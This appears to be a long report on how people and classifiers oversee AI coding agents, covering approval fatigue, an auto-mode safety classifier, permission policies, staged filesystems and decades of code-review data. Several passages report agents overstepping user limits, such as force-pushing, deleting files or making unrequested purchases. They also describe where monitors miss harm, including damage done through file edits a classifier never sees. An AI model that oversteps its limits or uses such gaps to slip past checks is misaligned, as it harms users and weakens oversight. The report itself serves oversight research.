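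The same feature weakens the evidence for fatigue. The 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly get through more requests, they make up a larger share of those still clicking after 50, and some of the drop reflects that rather than fatigue. The older experiments on security warnings followed the same people over time, so they are better evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful.

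The largest gap in this study is that Anthropic doesn't report false alarm rates, either for harmless requests the testers refused or for harmless actions the classifier blocked. These rates matter because a person who refused every request would have a catch rate of 100% but make the agent useless. An earlier test provides some of the missing data for the classifier.

### A classifier in the approver's place

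Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes which actions the classifier checks and how. It doesn't check file reads or searches, or edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo through version control. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

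The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. A human approver usually lacks this protection, because the screen often shows the agent's account of why a command is safe. However, the restriction also means that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

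Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the 89% in the August study can't be the result of blocking nearly everything, unless the classifier became far stricter in between. Anthropic did change the classifier during those months, so the two numbers come from different versions as well as different actions.

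The 17% miss rate is less certain. It is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the classifier blocks about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six is correct, but a wrong block does little harm because the harness gives the agent the reason and the agent usually finds another way. A person would also do far better to review the 48 blocked actions than all 10,000, since one in six would be worth refusing instead of one in a thousand. The other two harmful actions would still get through.

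In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier treats this as permission for the agent to force-push, which replaces the branch's history on the shared server. The user knows whether they meant to allow that, which gives them an advantage over any model, provided they read the approval request. The testers in the August study had less of this advantage because the work wasn't their own.

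*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim is clear but the limits on what the agent may touch and how much it may change are less clear. The miss rate was significantly higher than Anthropic's 17%, largely because the agent could do damage through file edits that the classifier never receives. Ordinary work is less often this ambiguous, so the result doesn't estimate everyday risk. It does show that merge review has to cover file edits, because no earlier check does.

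Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who were skipping approvals altogether, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who was reading every request carefully. In the August article, it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The blogger Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode's classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

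### When approving is the whole job

Two other experiments from 2026 found much higher catch rates. In both, the participants' only task was to supervise an agent, and a large share of the actions they saw were unwanted.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

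One group had to approve or reject every action. They stopped 59.6% of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. In a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions by itself and sent the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participant. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the first group. They stopped 53.9% of the unwanted actions and allowed 96.9% of the necessary ones.

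Shortening the queue saved time but didn't help people catch more problems. The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% may be due to chance, because one group had only 34 people and the other 44. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence against shortening a queue of hundreds.

Some of these "misses" were actions outside people's instructions that they approved because they liked them. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action said yes. Only 7 of them let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the group's catch rate to 68%. A study that counts all such approvals as failures makes human approval look worse than it is.

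People in a third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, the group stopped only about 40% of unwanted actions. Yan concludes that choosing "ask" leaves the decision open. Likewise, a team that writes "ask" next to every kind of risky command has only postponed deciding which ones it would refuse.

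What the person sees on the screen seems to matter more than the length of the queue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

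Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
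| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from a log to an arranged summary, may have made no difference, because the estimated effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also refused more harmless requests when the screens showed more information, so part of the higher catch rate may come from general caution.

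A decision on the fuller screen takes 33 seconds, about twice as long as one on a short request. When attention is limited, a person could use that time to answer two short requests instead and catch 45% of the harm in each. If the two actions are equally risky, answering both short requests prevents more harm in total. Using the fuller screen for the first action alone is better when the second action's expected loss is less than about two thirds of the first's. This will often be the case in an agent's session, because the stakes differ so much between commands.

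The short description, which is closest to an ordinary approval prompt, gave a catch rate of 45%, more than three times Anthropic's 13.6%. The studies differ in their participants, actions and definitions of harm, so the exact cause of the gap is unclear. But the volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were bad, while Anthropic's testers were busy with another task and saw only one bad request in a whole session. A developer at work is in much the same position as those testers, so 13.6% is probably the better guide to everyday approvals. A team that assigns someone specifically to review a few risky requests carefully might catch 45% to 76% of the bad ones.

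### Why people stop reading

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. Researchers studied it in computer security warnings well before coding agents existed.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 102 students for three weeks. Every weekday, the students installed three apps on their own phones and ranked them. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

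At first, participants refused 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end of the three weeks, this had fallen to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those were for dangerous apps, so habituation can develop without frequent requests or a long run of harmless ones. Over the three weeks, the students could also learn that accepting a dangerous app had no visible consequence. That may explain part of the drop, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since nothing bad happened to either.

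In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the five days. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply as early as the second viewing of a warning. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly even early in their sessions.

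The experiment closest to Anthropic's design is in *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues. They showed people the same dialog box repeatedly, in quick succession, and then changed its message. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% noticed the change at once. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Like Anthropic's experiment, this one put an important message in a box that people had learned to dismiss, though the match between 14% and 13.6% is a coincidence.

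People can bring the habit of automatic approval from other software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Their data suggest that people were so used to licence agreements that they blindly accepted dialogs that looked similar. A developer who has clicked through thousands of dialog boxes may therefore approve an agent's requests out of habit from the first day.

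This much should carry over to agents, because an approval request for a deletion usually looks like one for a test run. The phone experiment suggests that making dangerous requests look different would help, though less than it did on the phones, because the students already knew which four permissions were forbidden and only had to read the list. A developer who reads a long shell command carefully may still not know what it will do.

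Psychologists also describe a decline in vigilance, where people watching for an occasional signal miss more signals as time passes. This describes developers who watch an agent's output so they can interrupt it better than it describes developers who approve each action, because an approval request stops the work and calls for an answer. Anthropic's study can't separate the effect of time from that of the number of requests, because both increased together.

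A third problem is that people searching for something miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare. In the experiments with high catch rates, 39% and 50% of the actions were unwanted, far more than real agents produce. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Mixing known-bad requests into the queue would give reviewers something to find as well as measure the catch rate, though it would take some of their time.

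Reviewers may also become less able to supervise agents over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who leave more and more work to agents lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation needed to supervise them. The paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and doesn't measure approvals. If its argument is right, even the careful reviewer a team reserves for risky commands will need to keep doing some of the work by hand.

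### Letting the command run before deciding

To approve a command before it runs, a person has to predict what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a system that stages the agent's changes so that, once the command has run, a person can decide whether to accept them. The name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent without approvals. Zhong, Liao and colleagues designed the system after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

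YoloFS is a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version, so it can keep working as if the change were real. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and saves a snapshot the agent can return to. The agent can't commit changes itself, so at the end the user sees the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

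Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve "make package", a command that normally bundles a program for release. The request looks routine, but this command deletes the source code, and the developer might have to read three scripts that call one another to find that out. With staging, the developer sees a list of deleted files while the originals are still safe. The list is like a Terraform plan, except that it comes from running the command instead of predicting its effects. The developer also makes one decision about the whole session instead of dozens about individual steps.

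Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted the documentation. Some commands were short, readable scripts, and others were compiled programs without source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it took the program apart, saw what the program would do and asked the user.

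With YoloFS, the real files stayed intact in all 11 tasks. In 8 of them, the agent itself noticed a problem in the list of changes and went back to the earlier snapshot. For instance, after running a tool that should only have checked the code for errors, it saw that two files were gone and judged this unusual. In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but took it for normal behaviour.

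A person would have to catch those three cases, but no person took part in the experiment. A program answered the approval requests and checked the files at the end. The experiment therefore shows that users could still have rejected the changes, but not how often they would. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing folder was easy to spot. In a separate speed test, Zhong and colleagues used YoloFS to commit more than 100,000 files at once, which is too long a list for anyone to read. The final review is also an approval request, and people may get used to accepting it if nearly every session is free of problems. Showing deletions and changes outside the project first would help.

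The evidence is stronger for the agent's own corrections, which require no human attention. An agent that sees the effects of each command can undo a mistake before building on it, which reduces the usual drawback of a late check.

To measure the burden on users, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| System | Tasks completed correctly | Times the user had to respond, per task |
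|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub's Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Google's Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

For tasks inside the project folder, YoloFS never asked the user for approval, while Claude Code on its own asked 0.8 times per task. Outside the folder the difference was small, with YoloFS asking 0.9 times per task and Claude Code 1.1. Codex asked as rarely as YoloFS because it ran commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asked only when a command needed to leave it. But in the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex showed the command without saying what it would destroy, so a user would still have had to guess whether to approve it.

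Staging works only for changes to files, because those are the only effects YoloFS can hold back. It can't undo a read once an agent has seen a password, so it asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The request names the file and the action the agent is attempting. If a build command tries to read the key to the user's servers, the user sees the name of the key file, whereas an ordinary request would show only the build command. The user can also save the answer as a rule for next time.

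Like Claude Code's file copies, staging doesn't cover databases or outside services, so an email goes out as soon as the agent sends it. In the online shop example, YoloFS would have staged all of the agent's edits to the payment code, but the orders would still be gone.

YoloFS could have helped one step earlier, when the agent looked up the database password. By default, YoloFS lets the agent read files inside the project without approval, and such passwords are often stored there, so the developer would have to add a rule for that file. The developer would then be asked once, with a file name that anyone on the team would recognise. Approval would let the agent use the password for the rest of the session, so the commands it then sends to the live database would still need a separate check.

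## Defect detection by stage in software written by people

A person who approves an agent's commands can stop it from deleting a database, but will rarely notice that its code charges customers the wrong amount. Unless someone finds that mistake in the plan, the code or the tests, customers will. Programmers make such mistakes too, and since the 1970s software companies have counted how many each check finds and how long the repairs take.

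### Formal inspections

The best-known early figures come from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a meeting in which about four people go through a design or a program piece by piece. Everyone studies the material beforehand. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the meeting. One participant, usually the programmer, explains the logic aloud while the others look for errors. They note each error and move on without discussing solutions. Whoever wrote the material repairs it later, and the moderator checks the repairs. If the repairs change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Teams held one inspection for the finished design and another for the code, before anyone tested it.

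Fagan measured an inspection by the share of the product's existing errors that it found. Nobody knows the total number of errors at the time, so it has to be calculated later by adding the errors found in later stages to those the inspection found. At the insurance company Aetna, two inspections of a 4,439-statement program written by two programmers found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, which runs each part of a program separately, found another 8 per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The inspections had therefore found 38 of every 46 known errors, or 82%.

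Unit testing found only 18% of the errors, but by this count it caught every error that reached it. A stage's share of all defects is a poor guide to its catch rate unless one also knows how many defects earlier stages missed. The 82% found before unit testing also depends on the count being complete. If another 10 errors per thousand statements had gone undetected, the true rate would have been 68%.

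Fagan had a stake in the method. By the time of *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he was president of his own firm, Michael Fagan Associates, and working on what he called the "Fagan Defect-Free Process". Other figures are less favourable, though several measure something different. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites an estimate by the software researchers Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of defects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) gives the share of defects that teams removed before coding began, in its own data and in two earlier collections.

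| Software | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna's program | Errors found by the two inspections, out of all known errors | 82% |
| One systems programming project, also from Fagan | The same, out of errors reported during development | About two thirds |
| Boehm and Basili's general estimate | Defects that reviews catch | 60% |
| 171 projects, 2006–2014 | Defects removed before coding | 44% |
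| Large projects that emphasised early checks | Defects removed before coding, out of those removed before testing | 52% |
| NASA robotics projects | Defects removed before coding | 58% |

The last three figures depend on how many mistakes people made before coding as well as on how well they looked for them. They still show that careful teams can find around half of their defects before there is any code to run.

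Such checking takes a lot of time. At the reading and meeting speeds that Fagan reports for Aetna, four people would spend about 24 person-hours on the two inspections of a thousand statements. The project still took 46.5 programmer days instead of the 62 that the company's estimating program had predicted, and Fagan credits the inspections with the saving. But this compares a single project with a forecast, which may have been too high.

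### What a late repair costs

Fagan's other argument for early inspection is that correcting an error near its origin costs 10 to 100 times less than correcting it in the second half of a project. This claim became one of the most familiar rules in software engineering. According to a guide to inspections from Process Impact, a German company paid 14.5 times as much to fix a defect found in testing as one found by inspection, and 68 times as much to fix one found by a customer.

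Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. Boehm drew his curve from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the IBM figures were Fagan's. According to a later table based on the book, a mistake in the requirements (the description of what the software should do) costs 5 times as much to fix during design as at the start, 10 times during coding and 50 times during testing. One chart adapted from the book shows a 40-fold increase by acceptance testing, and another shows a 100-fold increase for large projects before delivery. The original data points are unpublished, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" means hours or money.

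Repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was. Menzies and colleagues examined a NASA report that listed nine sources for the rule and found that only Boehm's book was based on real projects. Four of the others were invented examples. They also found five later reports with their own data, some of which support a steep increase, but again they couldn't obtain the underlying numbers.

To test the rule, the researchers used 171 projects whose teams had recorded their work minute by minute. For each defect, a developer noted the stages at which it was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with there, so the results include the time spent finding a defect as well as fixing it. The table gives the median minutes per defect.

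| Stage where the mistake arose | In the first review of that stage | In unit testing | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

(Integration testing runs the parts of a program together, and system testing runs the whole.)

The statistical tests found an increase only for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The pattern was similar for difficult defects. Nine in ten requirements mistakes took no more than 42 minutes to fix in the first review and no more than 126 in system testing, a threefold rise. Repair times varied so widely that the tests could have missed a moderate increase, and most of the medians do rise slightly, but the tests would not have missed a 50-fold increase.

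All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the researchers. The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The records stop before release, so they exclude defects found by customers. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases well before release, so similar increases should have appeared in their own data. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, may appear only in some projects or only in very large ones, or may have faded as programming methods and tools made old code easier to change.

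### Where delay becomes expensive

Both sets of figures could be right if delay usually adds little work to a fix but adds a lot at two particular points. One comes when other people's work begins to depend on the mistake. That may never happen in a small project, and Boehm found that the effort of a fix rose less steeply with delay in small projects than in large ones. In a big system, a wrong decision about how services exchange data can force a dozen teams to rewrite their code. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code whose builders settled the risky design questions early. Design changes in that system took only about twice the effort of later changes.

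Release is the other point at which defects become more expensive. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a defect after delivery in a large project cost them 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing one early, though they supplied no data. Developer time is also only part of the cost after release. The online shop's double-payment bug might take 12 minutes to fix either before or after, but once the software is released, the shop also has to pay refunds and placate customers.

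The dispute matters for checkpoints because it can determine whether reading an agent's plan saves time. Suppose a person needs three minutes to read a plan and would spot half of the requirements mistakes in it. By the medians in the table, catching such a mistake in a first review instead of in system testing saves 24 − 13 = 11 minutes. Reading plans then saves time overall only if more than 55% of them contain a mistake, because 3 / (0.5 × 11) = 0.55. If late repair takes 50 times as long as early repair, each mistake caught saves 637 minutes and the threshold falls to about 1%.

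Menzies and colleagues have the better data, so a team shouldn't justify plan approval for small, self-contained tasks by the extra effort of late repairs. Plan approval can still be worthwhile if it prevents hours of misdirected work, catches a misunderstanding that every later check would miss, or covers a change that other teams will build on. The important thing is to check before mistakes become hard to fix, as builders do when they inspect pipes before pouring concrete, and that point may come long after the plan.

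### What reviewers find before a merge

Most companies have replaced Fagan's meetings with a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a diff on their own screens and write comments beside it. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers also classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Only 78 (14%) concerned defects, of which 65 were about slips in logic, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer code or removing unused lines.

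*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a second account from inside Microsoft, reports nearly the same figure. It found that about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability.

Mäntylä and Lassenius studied the problems reviewers agreed on, rather than counting comments. One of them observed nine reviews at an engineering software company, and they also analysed 23 student reviews. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company findings and 85% of the student findings concerned problems that did not affect what the program did, such as confusing names, duplicated code and missing explanations. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar split, 75 to 25, for more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review.

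The studies agree closely on the mix of findings, but they don't measure the catch rate. A reviewer could find every functional defect in a diff, and those defects would still be a small share of the findings if the code also contained many awkward names. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had already tested their code, which left fewer functional defects to find. None of these studies used planted defects or tracked the code afterward to find what reviewers had missed, so they don't show whether merge review catches 20% of functional defects or 80%.

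Maintainability findings are also valuable. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same job, in which adding features to the harder-to-maintain version took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. Still, a team that relies on merge review to keep harmful defects from customers should expect most of its reviewers' comments to be about something else. About a tenth of the maintainability findings concerned layout, and a formatting program can correct most of those without a person.

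Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of code review was understanding a change and the reason for it. The programmers surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files. One interviewee with more than nine years at the company had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

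Reviewers' comments become more useful as they get to know the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers considered only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the third review of it. A team with little reviewing time may therefore gain more by sending changes to someone who knows the files than by adding a second reviewer who doesn't.

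### Whether reviewed code fails less often

If merge review catches many defects, thoroughly reviewed code should cause fewer problems after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, using three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the image-processing toolkits VTK and ITK. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component during the six months after a release, then compared components whose changes had received more review with those whose changes had received less.

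Their counts for two releases of Qt allow a simple comparison:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |

The difference is large in the second release and could be due to chance in the first. In both releases, many components had defects even though someone had reviewed every change.

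McIntosh and colleagues then used a statistical model to allow for differences in size, complexity and past defects. They estimated up to two additional defects in a component with very little reviewed code, and up to five where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. These are upper estimates because the researchers rounded fractions of a defect up to whole numbers. Changes that nobody had discussed were associated with more defects in all three releases they examined. The same team reported in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015) that the reviewers' expertise also mattered.

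The result did not hold up well when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended on which of several closely related measurements the analyst kept in the model. Models without review data fitted as well or better. McIntosh, whom they consulted, also thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones. The most reliable predictors were past defects, the size of the component and who had written it.

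Krutauz and colleagues offer an explanation for the earlier result. Changes without discussion tend to occur in files that have had many defects before, and those files continue to have them. The lack of discussion may therefore be more a sign of defect-prone code than a cause of defects.

Their reanalysis doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review for every change and about nine in ten Qt components were fully reviewed, which left little unreviewed code for comparison. Teams may also review risky code more carefully, which would hide a real benefit. A company could test this by skipping review for a random selection of harmless-looking changes, but none of these researchers had data from such an experiment. For now, the evidence that merge review reduces defects after release is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests, and the share of changes reviewed is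 a poor measure of safety.

### How much a reviewer can read

The most widely quoted limits on code review come from a study at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews, covering every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code. Smart Bear, which sold the review software, analysed the results and published a summary on CM Crossroads. The summary recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at once, at no more than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

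Smart Bear had an interest in showing that light, tool-based review works, and its evidence for the limits is indirect. It measured reviewers' effectiveness by the number of defects they found per thousand lines, which fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes may have fewer defects per line because much of their code is routine, and reviewers may go quickly through simple code because there is little in it to find.

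The study counted defects loosely. Conley, who summarised it on a blog, explains that the analysts didn't fully trust the defects logged in the software, so they instead read the discussions in 300 of the reviews and counted any change that would not have happened without the review. Going by Mäntylä and Lassenius's findings, most of those changes would have been maintainability improvements.

Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments began to fall noticeably at around 20 changed files. Fagan had already advised limiting sessions to two hours because inspectors found fewer errors after that. We can safely conclude that people review small changes better than large ones, but not that 400 lines is a threshold.

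Reviewing at the recommended speed also takes far less time than Fagan's method. One reviewer reading 400 lines an hour spends two and a half hours on a thousand lines, about a tenth of the time that Aetna's two inspections would have taken from a team of four. A company that has adopted the lighter method can't assume it has kept the 82% catch rate.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews that Smart Bear studied, the author had added notes to guide the reviewers, and those reviews found hardly any defects. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to confirm what the author said instead of thinking for themselves. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who reviews work that comes with a fluent explanation. Smart Bear read 300 of the reviews with notes and favoured the first possibility, because many reviewers had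 argued with the notes. Those arguments are some evidence that reviewers thought independently, but Smart Bear couldn't see the mistakes that authors had corrected before the review began.

### Several imperfect checks in a row

Few teams rely on a single check, and how much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose a program with 100 defects goes through automated tests, a merge review and acceptance testing. Each would catch 60% of the defects if it came first, which is the rate Boehm and Basili give for reviews.

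If the checks fail independently, each lets through 40% of the defects that reach it, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% escape all three. If they all miss exactly the same defects, the second and third add nothing and 40% escape. The actual escape rate is probably between these two figures. In the middle column of the table, 75 of the defects are ordinary slips, and each check catches 80% of them. The other 25 come from misunderstanding what the customer wanted, and none of the checks can find them.

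| Defects remaining after | Independent failures | A quarter invisible to every check | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Merge review | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| Acceptance testing | 6.4 | 25.6 | 40 |

A team that multiplied the three rates would expect about 6 defects to reach customers, but the real number could be 26 or 40. The team can see signs of this in its own records if later stages catch a smaller share of defects than expected. With independent failures, merge review catches 60% of the defects that reach it. In the middle column, it catches 12 of 40, or 30%, and acceptance testing catches about 9% of the rest. A low catch rate late in the sequence may therefore reflect which defects are left more than how carefully anyone looked.

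A team can also benefit from replacing a good check with one that catches far fewer defects on its own. Suppose the team drops acceptance testing and asks a customer to try the program instead. The customer notices 60% of the misunderstandings and none of the ordinary slips, which is only 15 of the original 100 defects. But all 15 are still present after the first two checks, so the customer's trial reduces the remaining defects from 28 to 13, about half as many as acceptance testing would have left.

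Real checks probably overlap in what they catch. Most of the defects that reviewers found at Microsoft were simple logic errors, often in unusual cases, and a good test could have caught many of them. Anthropic's testers likewise did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. A team can make checks more independent by basing them on different information. For example, a reviewer who reads the original request before looking at the tests may notice that both the code and the tests address the wrong problem.

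### Applying the figures to agents

The limits on reading also apply to agents' code, because the reader is still a person. At 400 lines an hour, a developer needs five hours to review 2,000 lines, and an agent can write that much in far less time. Unless the team adds reviewers or reduces the amount of code, people will have to read faster or skip parts. Dividing the work into smaller changes makes each review easier but doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read.

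Catch rates transfer much less well, because they depend on the mix of defects. An agent that runs the tests and corrects its errors before asking for a review may have removed most of the simple slips that reviewers are good at finding. If it also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, as in the middle column of the table. Only measurements of reviews of agent-written changes can show how well people review them.

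Ease of repair is probably a stronger reason to check later with agents than with people. An agent can rewrite a faulty function in minutes, and nobody has to interrupt other work to do it. A person still has to review the new version, though, so a mistake that forces a second reading of a long diff can take more attention than reviewing a short plan would have.

These decades of measurement include no figures on harmful actions during the work. In the records Menzies and colleagues analysed, a defect is any change a finished product needs to be correct. A programmer who emptied the shop's orders table while fixing the double payments would have had no defect to log, because the payment code was correct.

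## Reviewing agent-written code before it is merged

When an agent opens a pull request, it has finished its work on the code, but the shared code hasn't changed yet. The reviewer can see every line the agent added or removed and doesn't have to predict what a command will do. The reviewer can also choose when to read it, because the agent isn't waiting halfway through a task. Rejecting the change does little harm, since the shared code stays as it was and the agent can produce another version in minutes. These conditions are better for catching faulty code than those at any earlier checkpoint, but they only help if somebody reads the diff, and agents write diffs much faster than people can read them.

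### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

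AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, they could attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so its cause is unclear. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, which makes it a favourable case.

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Multiplying the volume by the shares that He and colleagues report shows approximately where the extra pull requests went:

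| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, and approvals without a comment tripled. Each reviewer's load had doubled, so it is unlikely that everyone who approved without commenting had read the diff carefully. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from 19%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

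Human review also took longer. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. That time includes waiting, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Among all pull requests that received comments, the slowest tenth used to take more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still 73 hours in 2026.

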